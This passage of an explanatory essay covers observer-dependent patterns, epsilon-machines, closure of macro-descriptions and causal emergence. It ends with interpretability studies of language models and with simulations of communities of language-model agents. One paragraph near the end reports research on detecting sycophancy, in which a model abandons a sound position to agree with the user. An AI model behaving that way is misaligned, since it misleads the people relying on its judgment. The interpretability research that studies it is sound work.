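The constant record has one causal state and a statistical complexity of 0 bits. The 0101 record has two equally likely causal states, so its complexity is 1 bit. The 0011 record has four, because either digit can follow a 0, so the observer has to remember the last two readings. Its complexity is 2 bits. All three observers can predict their own records perfectly.

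The instruments behind the 0101 and 0011 records have the same resolution, with two possible readings each, but only the 0011 observer can work out the hidden state. Any two successive readings are enough: 00 means that the device is now in b, 01 means c, 11 means d and 10 means a. The 0101 observer can never find out whether a 0 came from a or c.

All three observers are right about what they see, but each could also be wrong. For example, the 0101 observer would be wrong to expect two 1s in a row, or to conclude that the device has only two states. The observers also don't contradict each other. If the 0011 observer learns how the other instrument works, they can reconstruct the 0101 record exactly, though the 0101 observer cannot reconstruct the 0011 record. Crutchfield acknowledged this dependence on the instrument in the name "epsilon-machine", where epsilon stands for the instrument's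 limited accuracy.

### When finite machines keep growing

Crutchfield called detecting structure "inherently subjective, though essential", mainly because the best model of some data depends on the language the observer uses to write it. A scientist looking for the best model has to balance size against error, because the smallest possible model captures nothing and a model with no errors may be just a copy of the data. A model's size depends on the language it is written in, and an observer whose language cannot express a regularity will treat it as noise. Crutchfield compares this observer to someone who receives signals with a fixed codebook.

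Between general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length is at most a constant, but with a more restricted class of models it can be infinite. Crutchfield's method for dealing with this, hierarchical reconstruction, works as follows:

1. Build models in the simplest class, using more and more data.
2. If the models stop growing, keep that class.
3. If they keep growing, look for regularities among the model's own states, and use these to define a new kind of state in a more powerful class.
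4. Repeat until some class gives a finite model.

Crutchfield calls the third step innovation. An observer has to take it when the model is about to outgrow the available memory.

His main example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). When r is slightly above 3, x settles into alternating between two values. As r increases further, the length of the cycle doubles to 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each doubling takes a smaller increase in r than the last. At an r of about 3.57 the cycle becomes infinitely long, and chaos begins just above that value.

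Crutchfield recorded a 1 whenever x was above one half and a 0 whenever it was below. At the onset of chaos, his reconstruction produced a machine with 47 states, and longer histories produced more states without limit. But most of these states formed unbranched chains, and the strings along the chains followed a simple rule. Start with two strings, A = 0 and B = 1. At each step, replace A with two copies of B, and replace B with B followed by A:

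```
step    A           B
0       0           1
1       11          10
2       1010        1011
3       10111011    10111010
```

Each new B begins with the old one, so B grows into a single endless sequence. The rule for the strings is finite, but no finite-state machine can perfectly predict the sequence it describes. Crutchfield also gives an equivalent machine that prints one digit at a time. Its memory is a stack, in which only the top item is within reach. This machine is more powerful than any finite-state machine but less powerful than a general-purpose computer.

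Whether an observer needs the more powerful class depends on how many errors they can accept. The nth digit of B is 1 if n can be halved an even number of times before it becomes odd, and 0 otherwise. An observer who can only count to eight could predict that 10111010 repeats forever, and would get one digit in 24 wrong. Counting to 16 reduces this to one in 48. So an observer who accepts a 5% error rate can use an eight-state machine and treat the errors as noise, although nothing in the sequence is random.

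No finite-state machine predicts the sequence perfectly, whoever observes it. The observer decides to require perfect prediction and chooses a new class of models, and the data do not fully determine that choice. Crutchfield admits that nobody has a complete, ordered list of computational elements to try, so innovation always involves some undetermined discovery. Some classes also cannot be ranked by power. Two careful observers who agree about every digit might therefore end up with different finite models.

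### When the observer is part of the system

In Crutchfield's intrinsic emergence, the observer is part of the system and acts on the pattern, as traders do when they respond to the price they collectively set. The price would therefore affect the market even if no economist recorded it.

Here the observers are agents in the system, so the four choices are facts about them. An agent's sensors determine what it measures, and its resources limit its model. How often it predicts wrongly depends on the difference between its model's entropy rate and the true one, and the model's statistical complexity measures how much memory the agent needs. A better model is not always worth the extra memory, and Crutchfield gives the example of houseflies and humans, which coexist in the same environment.

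To find out what model an agent has, an analyst would look for signs that it remembers the past, that its responses correlate with its surroundings and that it makes decisions. But the analyst still has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in feedback* that any process that produces two sequences together could have come from two agents responding to each other. So the fact that a system can be described as interacting agents is no evidence that it contains any. Intrinsic emergence gives an objective reason to care about some patterns, but only once there is independent evidence that something in the system uses them.

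### Classical and quantum memory

An observer's choice of memory can even change which of two processes is simpler. Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2016), in *The Ambiguity of Simplicity*, show this with the Ising chain, a standard model of magnetism that consists of a long row of spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to align, and an external field favours up. If an observer reads the spins from left to right, only the last one helps predict the next, so there are two causal states.

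Heat makes the spins more random. At high temperatures, up and down are almost equally common, so a classical observer needs nearly one bit to remember the last spin, even though it hardly helps with prediction. A quantum memory can store the two causal states as overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can perfectly tell apart. The more similar the futures they predict, the more the quantum states overlap and the less memory they take. The formulas of Aghamohammadi and colleagues give these values for one strength of coupling and field, with temperature in the model's natural units:

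| Temperature | Classical memory, C (bits) | Quantum memory (bits) | Excess entropy, E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.265 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.079 | 0.028 |

The cooler chain is simpler for an observer with classical memory, but the hotter chain is simpler for one with quantum memory. A better quantum encoding could not restore the classical ranking, because any quantum memory needs at least E bits, which is 0.133 for the cooler chain, and the hotter chain already needs only 0.079. *Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity* (2017) reports an experiment in which physicists observed such a reversal in simulated Ising chains at different temperatures.

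Aghamohammadi and colleagues also prove that whenever a quantum model needs less memory than the classical one, some pair of processes must rank in the opposite order of complexity. For example, the even process has C and E both equal to 0.918 bits. Quantum memory always falls between E and C, so it is also 0.918 bits. The even process is therefore simpler than the hotter Ising chain when measured by classical memory, but far more complex when measured by quantum memory.

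They suggest that appeals to simplicity may be "fundamentally subjective". This seems too strong, since every number in the table is a fact and both kinds of observer make the same predictions. But the result counts against a single ranking of processes from simple to complex. This matters for definitions like Ladyman and Ross's, which need a fixed measure of simplicity because they exclude a pattern if a simpler one would do the same job.

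### Why observers who ask the same question must agree

Physicists have long argued about whether macroscopic quantities such as entropy describe the world or only our ignorance of it. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate*, find problems with both views. If entropy were only ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone knew little enough about it. If macrostates were purely objective, physicists would have to use a single level of description. But one theory describes a fluid by its overall temperature and pressure, another describes it by how these vary from place to place, and both work well.

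In Shalizi and Moore's solution, the observer chooses what to measure, and the dynamics determine the macro-states. Measurements sort micro-states into groups. If the current group does not predict future measurements as well as the whole history does, the observer has to divide it further. If two groups give the same predictions, the observer can merge them. The resulting groups are the causal states of the measurements, and they are the unique best coarse-graining of this kind. Two observers who measure the same things and want the best possible predictions therefore end up with the same macro-states.

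A piece of iron responds differently to a magnetic field depending on which fields it has been exposed to before. To predict the response, an observer who records only the field has to keep track of this history or start measuring the iron's magnetisation, which makes the history unnecessary. With some liquid crystals, an observer can instead record more than prediction requires. Their rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends, so which end points up is a matter of chance, and the observer can ignore it without predicting any worse.

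Observers who measure different things can get different macro-states. Shalizi and Moore hold that "Nature has no preferred questions", but they think some questions have more useful answers. They measure a variable's predictive efficiency as E/C, the share of the stored information that helps to predict the future. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the internal energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying it takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict its value a millisecond later, so its efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the exact state of all the atoms takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and the efficiency is only about 0.5, even over a nanosecond.

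Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse-grained variable emerges from a more detailed one if we can predict it more efficiently than the detailed one. This criterion explains why a physicist might prefer the energy to a list of atoms, but it does not identify a single best description. The 0101 and 0011 records both have an efficiency of 1, although an observer can recover the hidden state from only one of them.

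### When one observer's variables translate into another's

Two people can make the same predictions and still explain them with different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one person's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, X and Y. Each agent uses a hidden variable to explain how X and Y are related. Alice's variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

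- Mediation: once L is known, X and Y are independent, so P(X, Y | L) = P(X | L) P(Y | L).
- Redundancy: either set of observations is enough to determine L, so H(L | X) = H(L | Y) = 0.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. An observer can estimate it accurately from any sizeable region of the gas. Once the observer knows the temperature, examining the molecules in one region adds almost nothing to what they know about those in a distant region.

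Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, then it is determined by any variable of Bob's that also makes X and Y independent. This is because Bob's variable must contain any information that X and Y share, and X and Y each contain the value of Alice's variable. They also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. Bob could use X itself as his variable, or Y, since either makes the two sets independent. So Alice's variable can be a function of every variable Bob might choose only if it is a function of X alone and also of Y alone.

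The golden mean process shows what can happen without redundancy. Suppose Alice and Bob study a finished record and want to explain how the part before some moment relates to the part after it. Alice uses the last symbol before that moment, and Bob uses the first symbol after it. Either variable makes the two parts independent. But if Bob's symbol is 1, Alice's is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so Bob's variable doesn't determine hers. In the even process, the causal state is a natural latent because either part of the record determines it. If Alice uses the causal state, any variable Bob finds that makes the two parts independent must therefore determine hers.

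The theorems also tolerate small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's exact bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

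The theorems require the agents to agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the observations, which is demanding. In many cases no natural latent exists. Even when one does, the theorems show that a translation is possible but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which of each other's words refer to natural latents.

### What trained networks represent

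Researchers can use neural networks to test whether a predictor that learns from data finds the states the theory requires. An observer who knows how a source works but cannot see its hidden state can track the probability of each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. For the earlier device with two hidden settings, the belief states correspond exactly to the causal states.

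In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer processing text keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which successive layers read and add to. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form an intricate fractal.

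The transformer's residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. The researchers used linear regression to convert these numbers into points in the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal by itself.

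Another source repeatedly produced two random bits and then a third that showed whether they differed. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but not for later ones. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but were a much weaker match for differences in next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the transformer had kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

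Some of this was expected, because a predictor must distinguish the causal states to predict as well as possible. The experiments also showed that ordinary training can find these distinctions and store them simply enough for a linear map to recover them. However, the researchers had designed the sources and knew which beliefs to look for.

A predictor's computing resources can affect how it represents a pattern, even when the data determine which pattern it needs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes many earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that parallel processing distorts the geometry of the beliefs. It derives the distorted shapes from the transformer's architecture and reports finding them in trained networks.

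It is harder to tell whether large language models represent beliefs in this way, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that together behaved like a point in a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. In five, the point's position predicted the next word better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled control groups passed this test.

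Only one of the five groups also scored well when Levinson tried to change the model's output by moving the point. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.419, but one of the control groups scored 0.358, so the evidence is weak. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

Ehrlich and colleagues returned to artificial data, this time from two interacting agents. Their transformers stored a separate belief about each agent, and linear regression recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way towards what Bayes' rule would give for the new belief. Replacing beliefs did not steer the predictions for every process they tried.

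Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions than a joint belief. If each agent has three hidden states and one of them has three possible actions, a joint belief needs 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 10. The saving grows quickly with more agents. But Ehrlich and colleagues found that coarse-graining the agents' behaviour can destroy this saving. An observer who sees only a summary of what the agents do may therefore need a more complicated model than one who sees every action.

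### How much realism is left?

A pattern can depend on the observer and still be real if the observer's choices only determine which question they ask. Choosing an instrument and choosing between classical and quantum memory both work this way. Once the observer has chosen, the world determines the answer, and other observers can check it.

This is less clear for observers who have limited memory and accept errors. Suppose two people see the letters of the cycle a, b, c, d, but each can carry only one bit of memory from one step to the next. One remembers whether the last letter was in {a, b} or {c, d}, and after a expects b or c with equal probability. The other remembers whether it was in {a, c} or {b, d}, and after a expects b or d with equal probability. Both reduce their uncertainty about the next letter from two bits to one, which is the best anyone can do with one bit of memory. Yet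 they will often make different predictions, and neither can work out what the other remembers.

This is a small version of Dennett's disagreement over Ella. The uniqueness theorems don't apply, because they cover only perfect predictors. Even so, the two people don't disagree about any fact, and if they combined their memories, they could predict every letter. Their situation is a problem only for a realist who thinks one of the two summaries must be the correct one.

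Dennett can accept this, since he never claimed that there was only one good interpretation. It is a bigger problem for Ladyman and Ross, who want to use real patterns to say what exists. Their best option is probably to emphasise patterns that many different observers would have to recognise. Ladyman's requirement of independent measurements selects such patterns informally, and the redundancy condition for natural latents does something similar mathematically. Temperature does well by both standards. But Shalizi and Moore ask why temperature is a good macro-variable for almost everything, including systems with completely different microscopic physics, and they know of no answer.

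## When can a higher-level description do without the details?

Temperature is a useful macro-variable partly because anyone who knows it can usually ignore the individual molecules. Many other summaries don't allow this. If health officials record how many people in a town have flu each day, the record will probably compress well, because the numbers rise and fall along a smooth curve. But if forty people are ill today, tomorrow's number depends on whether they are schoolteachers or people who rarely leave home, which the daily count doesn't include.

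An artificial example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a machine tosses a coin once per tick and stores each result for one tick before displaying it. The coin lands heads nine times in ten, so a record of the display compresses to 0.469 bits per toss and easily passes Dennett's test. Someone who sees only the display can do no better than predict heads every time, but opening the machine would reveal the next result.

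A macro-description is closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full micro-description would. Let X be the micro-description and Z the macro-description that a coarse-graining produces from it. Then Z is closed if

I(past of Z; next L values of Z) = I(past of X; next L values of Z) for every L.

The left side can never be larger than the right, because the micro-record determines the macro-record. For the coin machine, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.469 bits. Closure is a strict form of Franklin and Robertson's screening off. It concerns only the future of Z, so a closed description can be useless for predicting the details it omits.

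### A chain with three states

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Here is one with three states:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Call state 1 A, and merge states 2 and 3 into a block called B. From state 2, the chain leaves the block with probability 0.3 and stays in it with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. From state 3, it also leaves with probability 0.3 and stays with probability 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Finding out which of the two states the chain is in therefore doesn't help anyone predict when it will leave B. The merged chain is exact:

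| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the long run, this chain spends 60% of its time in A. Knowing the current macro-state reduces uncertainty about the next macro-state by 0.185 bits, from 0.971 to 0.786. Knowing the current micro-state reduces it by exactly the same amount.

The general condition is lumpability. For any two blocks of states, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. The merged process is then also a Markov chain, and its transition probabilities don't depend on how the original chain starts.

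A chain can have more than one closed description. Merging states 1 and 3 also works, because each moves to state 2 with probability 0.1. Neither description can be derived from the other, so closure doesn't single out one correct macro-level. Merging states 1 and 2 fails, because state 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.1 and state 2 does so with probability 0.2.

A description can also be closed without being lumpable, if its user remembers more than the current macro-state. In the 0011 record of the earlier four-state cycle, the current reading isn't enough to predict the next, but the last two readings together are, so knowing the device's internal state wouldn't improve the prediction.

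### How close is close enough?

Exact closure requires some probabilities to be exactly equal, so real systems will rarely have it. A macro-description is approximately closed if the micro-description would improve its predictions only slightly. For example, merging states 1 and 2 in the chain above gives an approximately closed description. The micro-state carries 0.156 bits of information about the next macro-state, and the merged description loses at most 0.008 bits of that.

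*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, a 2026 paper, measures the error by comparing two ways of predicting. The first lets the micro-system run and then coarse-grains the result. The second coarse-grains first and then applies the macro-level rule. With states 1 and 2 merged, the first method gives a 10% or 20% chance that state 3 comes next, depending on the true starting state. The second gives 12.2% in both cases.

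The acceptable error depends on what the observer wants to predict and how far ahead. If the observer feeds each prediction into the next, errors can accumulate that a one-step test would not reveal. The definition of closure avoids this problem by requiring equality for every L, but a practical test can check only some values of L.

### Three kinds of closure

When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the state of each electron in the transistors. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when natural systems have a level that works like this. They compare three machines, each of which sorts pasts into groups that give the same predictions:

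| Machine | Which pasts it sorts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-level epsilon-machine | micro | micro |
| Upsilon-machine | micro | macro |
| Macro-level epsilon-machine | macro | macro |

The upsilon-machine is the new one. Its states contain exactly those micro-level distinctions that make a difference to the macro-level future. With these machines, Rosas and colleagues define three ways in which a macro-level can be self-contained:

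- **Informational closure** is the condition already given, that the macro-level past predicts the macro-level future as well as the micro-level past does.
- **Causal closure** means that the states of the upsilon-machine and the macro-level epsilon-machine match one to one. Every distinction that matters to the macro-level is then visible at that level, so someone who wants to control its future never needs to adjust finer details.
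- **Computational closure** means that the macro-level epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro-level one. Each micro-level causal state then corresponds to a single macro-level causal state.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The upsilon-machine is the smallest predictor of the macro-level that can use micro-level data. So if macro-level data alone allow equally good predictions, the best predictor built from them must have the same states as the upsilon-machine.

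This result is less surprising than it sounds, because both definitions are about prediction. The causal reading also requires that the micro-description includes everything relevant and that its probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise, a causally closed description may guide interventions no better than the earlier barometer readings.

They also prove that informational closure implies computational closure if the macro-state depends only on the current micro-state. A micro-level causal state fixes the probabilities of every micro-level future, and therefore of every macro-level future, so each state of the upsilon-machine is a group of micro-level causal states. If the macro-level is informationally closed, its epsilon-machine has the same states as the upsilon-machine and is therefore a coarse-graining of the micro-level epsilon-machine.

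The converse is false, because a description can be computationally closed even when the details would improve prediction. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state chain that behaves like the coin machine with a fair coin. The display looks completely random, so its epsilon-machine has one state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of any other machine. The display is therefore computationally closed, but someone who can see inside the machine can still predict every result.

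The implication can also fail if the macro-state depends on earlier micro-states. Suppose a macro-description lists the last two tosses of a fair coin. It is informationally closed, because one of the two tosses it will list next is already on the list and nobody can predict the other. The macro-description's epsilon-machine needs two states to store the latest toss, but the coin's has only one, so the first can't be a coarse-graining of the second. Rosas and colleagues instead use a record that shows each micro-state one tick late. But unless the process is deterministic, that record isn't informationally closed, for the same reason that the coin machine's display isn't.

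These theorems assume discrete time, discrete values and statistics that stay the same over time. Under mild further conditions, informational closure also makes the micro-level epsilon-machine lumpable in the strong sense used above. This kind of lumpability depends only on transition probabilities. Computational closure guarantees only a weaker form, which can depend on how often each state occurs, so Rosas and colleagues consider informational closure more robust.

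### A gas in two chambers

One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, which has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each tick, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. The micro-description specifies where each molecule is, and the macro-description gives only the number z in the first chamber. At the next tick,

- z falls by one with probability qz/n,
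- z rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n,
- z stays the same with probability 1 − q.

None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are where, so the chain is lumpable and the count is closed in all three senses. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion arrangements but only 41 counts, and a simulation of the count alone is exact. Choosing which molecules to put in each chamber also gives no extra control over the count's future.

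The count still leaves out most of what is predictable about the gas. If q is one half, the current arrangement of the 40 molecules carries about 36.3 bits of information about the next arrangement, but the current count carries only about 2.2 bits about the next count. The remaining 34 bits, roughly, concern the positions of individual molecules. The comparison with software fits well here, because a program's user can ignore most of what happens in the hardware but an engineer can't.

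Rosas and colleagues point out that the same kind of closure can speed up simulations of refugee movements. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each place is enough to predict how those numbers will change. The amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of places, which is usually much smaller than the number of people.

Closure of this kind often comes from symmetry. In the Ehrenfest model, swapping any two molecules leaves the rules unchanged. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proves for Markov processes in general that if a symmetry leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, merging all the states it turns into one another gives a closed description.

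Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that store patterns and settle into one that resembles their starting state. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One macro-description kept only the evidence for each letter, and others also kept some information about orientation. These descriptions predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random coarse-grainings of the same size did.

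Symmetry guarantees closure, but a description can be closed without an exact micro-level symmetry. In the three-state chain, swapping states 2 and 3 changes the transition probabilities, since state 2 repeats half the time and state 3 repeats 60% of the time. Merging them still gives a closed description because both have the same probability of moving to state 1.

### Closed but not interesting

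A coarse-graining that maps every micro-state to the number 1 is closed, because nobody needs details to predict that the next value will be 1. A record of pure noise is also closed if nothing else in the system helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues can identify both cases because each has an epsilon-machine with only one state.

Other closed descriptions are simple but not trivial. In one example, cells are arranged in a ring, and each cell is lit at the next tick if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are lit now. The parity of the total number of lit cells (whether it is odd or even) never changes, so it carries one bit of information forever if all starting patterns are equally likely. The epsilon-machine for the parity has two states, one for odd and one for even. If the rule instead counts only the cell and one neighbour, the total is even after the first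 tick whatever the starting pattern, and the machine has one state.

Excluding the trivial cases still doesn't separate useful macro-variables from arbitrary ones. In the earlier poll of people who ignore each other and mostly repeat their answers, the vowel-surname count is closed and its epsilon-machine isn't trivial. The same is true of the count for almost any other group a pollster might choose. The pollster therefore needs some other reason to think a count is worth predicting, since closure only means that further detail wouldn't improve the prediction.

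Closure is also stricter than Dennett's test. The case of Ella shows that belief talk isn't closed, but this seems a poor reason to give it up, since almost nobody could use the neural details in time. A sensible requirement is that the errors from ignoring the details are small enough for the purpose, which makes closure a matter of degree.

A pattern is closed if it can do without the rest of a description. Ladyman and Ross's redundancy condition concerns the reverse, whether the rest of the description could make the pattern unnecessary. The count in the Ehrenfest model is closed, but someone who has the positions of all the molecules can easily calculate it. Whether it is redundant depends on how much weight the condition gives to the effort of working with a trillion arrangements.

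### Measures of causal emergence

Another group of researchers compares levels by the strength of their causal relationships. To compute their original measure, effective information, they set a system to each of its states equally often and calculate the mutual information between that state and the next. A macro-level can score higher than its micro-level if merging states removes enough noise.

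For the three-state chain, merging states 2 and 3 lowers effective information from 0.290 bits to 0.191, although the merged description is exactly closed. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that effective information underestimates causal emergence, and uses measures that account for the number of states. One of them divides effective information by its largest possible value. On this measure, the merger raises the chain's score from 0.183 to 0.191. The increase is small, but it means that whether a merger counts as a gain or a loss can depend on how the measure is scaled.

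Hoel first discards macro-levels that don't accurately describe how the micro-level behaves, then scores the rest. Closure and causal strength are therefore partly complementary. Closure concerns whether a level can be predicted from its own states, and causal strength concerns how reliably those states determine one another. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that some later versions of the theory also require macro-states to predict micro-states to a set accuracy, a requirement that closure deliberately leaves out.

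Calculating effective information for a macro-level also requires deciding what it means to set a macro-state. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) does this by choosing one of the macro-state's micro-states at random, each with equal probability. If an experimenter sets the block of states 1 and 2 this way, the chance that state 3 comes next is 15%, compared with 12.2% when the chain runs undisturbed. If the merger is lumpable, as it is for states 2 and 3, every way of choosing among the micro-states gives the same macro-level result.

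A further family of measures looks for information that the parts hold only jointly. A common one, Ψ, starts with what a macro-variable reveals about its own future and subtracts what each part reveals separately:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later).

The parity of the ring of cells has Ψ = 1 bit. The current parity determines the next parity, but the state of any single cell gives no information about the next parity.

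Ψ can go wrong when the parts share information. If ten birds always fly in the same direction, each may reveal the same bit about where the flock will go. Ψ subtracts this bit ten times and comes out at −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back information that the formula has subtracted more than once. The first correction adds back what all the parts share, and further corrections deal with smaller groups. They tried it on simulated flocks and on real schools of fish:

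| Group of ten | Ψ before | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated flock, some avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Schooling fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

A positive Ψ counts as evidence of emergence, so the correction changes the assessment of the rigid flock and the fish. With every correction applied, the rigid flock scores highest, although researchers had previously found a peak at moderate avoidance. Sas and colleagues want a finer range of simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. Their method requires much less computation than a full decomposition, but groups of ten are a modest test of a measure meant for large systems. A positive Ψ also doesn't establish closure, because the parts together might still predict the centre of mass better than its own past does.

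### Looking for macro-states inside a language model

An engineer can read every number inside an open language model and still not know what it is about to do. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, tried to learn an approximately closed macro-description of a model from its internal activity. Their method, RET, works as follows:

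1. Run a fixed language model on text and record its activations at a middle layer. The micro-state is the full list of these activations up to the current token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Train a small network, the encoder, to compress the micro-state into 128 numbers, the macro-state.
3. Train a second network to predict the next macro-state from the current one alone, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

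The encoder could learn to output a constant, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu take the target of each prediction from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. This worked in practice without any extra penalty for constant outputs.

They tested closure on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Pythia-160M, using mathematics problems and children's stories. The models always output their most likely next token, so each micro-state determined the next. If a predictor got the next macro-state wrong, then either the current macro-state lacked the necessary information or the predictor failed to use it.

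In the four tests, RET's macro-states predicted their successors with an R² between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The best alternative in each test scored between 0.57 and 0.79. The alternatives included the raw activations, a standard compression to 128 numbers, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once.

RET had an advantage because it was the only method trained to make its own next state predictable. Each method also had to predict a different target, so a method could score higher by leaving out whatever was hard to predict. Slow change alone probably doesn't explain the result, since a sparse autoencoder trained to change slowly did worse than the standard compression. The test covered only predictions one token ahead, so it supports approximate closure over short steps but leaves longer predictions untested.

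Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted the macro-states into 64 clusters and then 12 larger groups, and another language model named the groups after seeing examples. On mathematics problems, the groups corresponded to recognisable phases such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking the answer. A panel of language models compared accounts of the reasoning based on these groups with accounts based on the full text. RET's accounts averaged 5.74 out of 10 for similarity, compared with 4.86 and 3.52 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

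Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried to use the first 5–10% of a response to predict sycophancy, in which a model abandons a sound position to agree with the user. Macro-states learned without labels did better than chance but not especially well. When they added labelled examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses to the training, RET beat all the alternatives. A macro-state that predicts its own future well may therefore leave out what a particular observer wants to know.

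Finally, they altered the model's activations to push its macro-state towards a chosen cluster. The model normally added the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one, but after a push towards the cluster for recalling formulas, it used n(n + 1)/2. They couldn't make it add the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one, which suggests that steering works only between methods the model might already have used. In a broader test, pushing the model towards resolving ambiguities worked on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 for steering with sparse autoencoders.

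These interventions show that changing the macro-state can change what the model does. Causal closure also requires that different activations with the same macro-state lead to the same macro-level future. To test this directly, one could replace one set of activations with another that has the same 128 numbers and check whether the later macro-states stay the same.

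## Do groups of AI agents have compact, predictive descriptions?

An engineer who could predict one language model perfectly would still have to work out what happens when many models respond to one another. Several researchers have tried to predict how such groups behave without simulating every agent, mostly with models that physicists first developed for magnets and epidemics. These models work well in simple experiments, but only when researchers choose the right macro-variables.

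### Opinions under social pressure

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 10,000 communities of language-model agents, typically with 32 agents each. Every community discussed one question with two possible answers, either a mathematics problem or a political statement. The agents had different personas, such as a short personal profile or the worked solution to a different mathematics problem. A fixed network connected them, and each link was either friendly or unfriendly.

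In each of eight rounds, each agent read the latest messages from its contacts, sorted into a friendly and an unfriendly inbox. It then gave an answer and wrote a short message with one reason for it. The study used four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

El and colleagues keep only each agent's answer, +1 or −1, and discard everything the agents wrote. Their rule for the next answer comes from the Ising model of magnetism, with answers in place of spins:

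P(agent i answers +1 next) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where

h = a × (sum of friendly contacts' answers) + b × (sum of unfriendly contacts' answers) + gᵢ.

The last term, gᵢ, is the agent's own leaning, which the rule estimates from numerical summaries of the persona and the question. If h is 0, both answers are equally likely. If h is 1, the agent answers +1 with probability 73%, and if h is 3, with probability 95%. El and colleagues write the rule with three couplings, one of which applies to all contacts, but that version is equivalent to this one. Their fitted couplings give these weights:

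| Model | Maths: friendly, a | Maths: unfriendly, b | Politics: friendly, a | Politics: unfriendly, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

A negative b would mean that agents move away from their unfriendly contacts. This clearly happened only with GPT-4o-mini on political statements. In six of the eight settings, agents also moved towards their unfriendly contacts, though less strongly. A community can stay split into two camps only if something pushes the camps apart, so these weights explain why most communities drifted towards consensus.

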